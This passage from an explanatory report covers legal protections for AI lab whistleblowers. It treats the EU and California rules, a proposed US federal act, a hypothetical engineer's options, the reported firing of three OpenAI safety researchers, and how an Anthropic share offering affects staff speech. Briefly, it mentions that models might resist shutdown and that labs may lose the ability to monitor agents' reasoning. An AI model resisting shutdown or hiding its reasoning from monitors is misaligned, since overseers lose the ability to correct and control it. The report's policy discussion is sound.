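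**The European Union.** A 2019 directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, but California's SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this omission could discourage people in the Bay Area from speaking up, because both partners in a couple there often work in AI.

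The directive doesn't cover dangers that are entirely lawful. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless project is more likely to break the law in Europe than in the US. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency.

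### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect people who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken a law.

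Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill's supporters include Jay Obernolte, the House Republican leading the effort to override state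 AI laws.

### An engineer who wants to tell a senator

Suppose an engineer works on pretraining at a San Francisco lab that plans to train a much larger model before fixing known problems with the current one. The engineer thinks this is reckless, knows of no law against it, and wants to tell a US senator.

How safe that is depends on what the engineer says:

- **An opinion.** "My company is moving too fast, and Congress should regulate training" reveals no secrets, so it probably breaches no confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower law doesn't protect it, but California's rule on political activity might.
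- **Details of the plan.** The size of the training run, its date and the results of internal tests are almost certainly confidential. SB 53 offers little help, because a pretraining engineer may not be a covered employee, and LawAI warns that "a federal authority" may not include members of Congress.
- **Evidence of a broken promise.** If the company's published safety plan says that it will fix such problems before training a larger model, the project may be illegal after all. Any employee could then report it to a government agency, though a single senator may not count as one.

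A safety researcher at the same lab could also take the details to California's attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the training run posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. So they might be free to give a state official information that they couldn't safely give their own senator. But the attorney general has no clear power to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law.

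A Senate committee could open an inquiry and ask the engineer for evidence. California protects employees who give information to a public body holding an inquiry, but only if the information is about suspected lawbreaking. Under the proposed federal act, the engineer could warn Congress directly about a substantial and specific danger. Until the act passes, it is probably safest for the engineer to give the senator an opinion without the details and suggest questions to ask the company.

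### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that this included sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

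Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all pressed OpenAI on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and questioned OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Wang and Korbak gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Korbak said he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express,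 2026).

Balesni said the company had complained that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

On October 8, they published a four-page letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to the press and said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In their main recommendations, which did not include getting their jobs back, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts.

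OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. It agreed that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

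Both sides agree that OpenAI cited the handling of sensitive information. The company has not said publicly what the information was or which rules each person broke. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR, which is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account. Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He has published no internal document to support this, and he says the company put nothing in writing.

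Their work with outsiders fits either explanation, because employees who deal with outside investigators have more chances both to irritate executives and to break the rules on confidential information. Zvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private, but he is still sceptical because of the company's record, which includes its 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner says that was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board.

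SB 53 protects at most some of what the three said. The law doesn't list private organisations such as METR among those who may receive a protected report. But OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss Korbak for warning his managers if California law governed his contract and he had reasonable cause to believe that losing the ability to monitor agents created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. He would still have to show that the warnings contributed to the decision to dismiss him.

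### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's planned share sale gives it another reason to watch what employees say. US securities law limits how a company and people acting for it may promote its shares around an offering, so lawyers often tell all staff not to discuss the business. A warning that the product could kill everyone would probably not count as promotion, but shareholders might later use an employee's statement in a lawsuit if it contradicts what the company has told investors.

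Anthropic has given investors 93 pages of risks, which could make some warnings safer for its staff. An employee who writes that models might resist shutdown reveals no secret, because the company has already said so. The results of an unpublished test would still be confidential, and after the share sale they could also be inside information that affects the share price.

Staff would gain some protection too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including those who report it to a member of Congress. If Anthropic told investors that it fixed known safety problems before training larger models, the Act would protect an employee who reasonably believed this was a lie and took the evidence to a senator. If the company had instead disclosed that it might train first and fix problems later, there might be no fraud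 to report.

Public trading would also weaken the kind of pressure that OpenAI put on departing staff in 2024. Once any initial restrictions on selling ended, former employees could sell their vested shares without the company's help.
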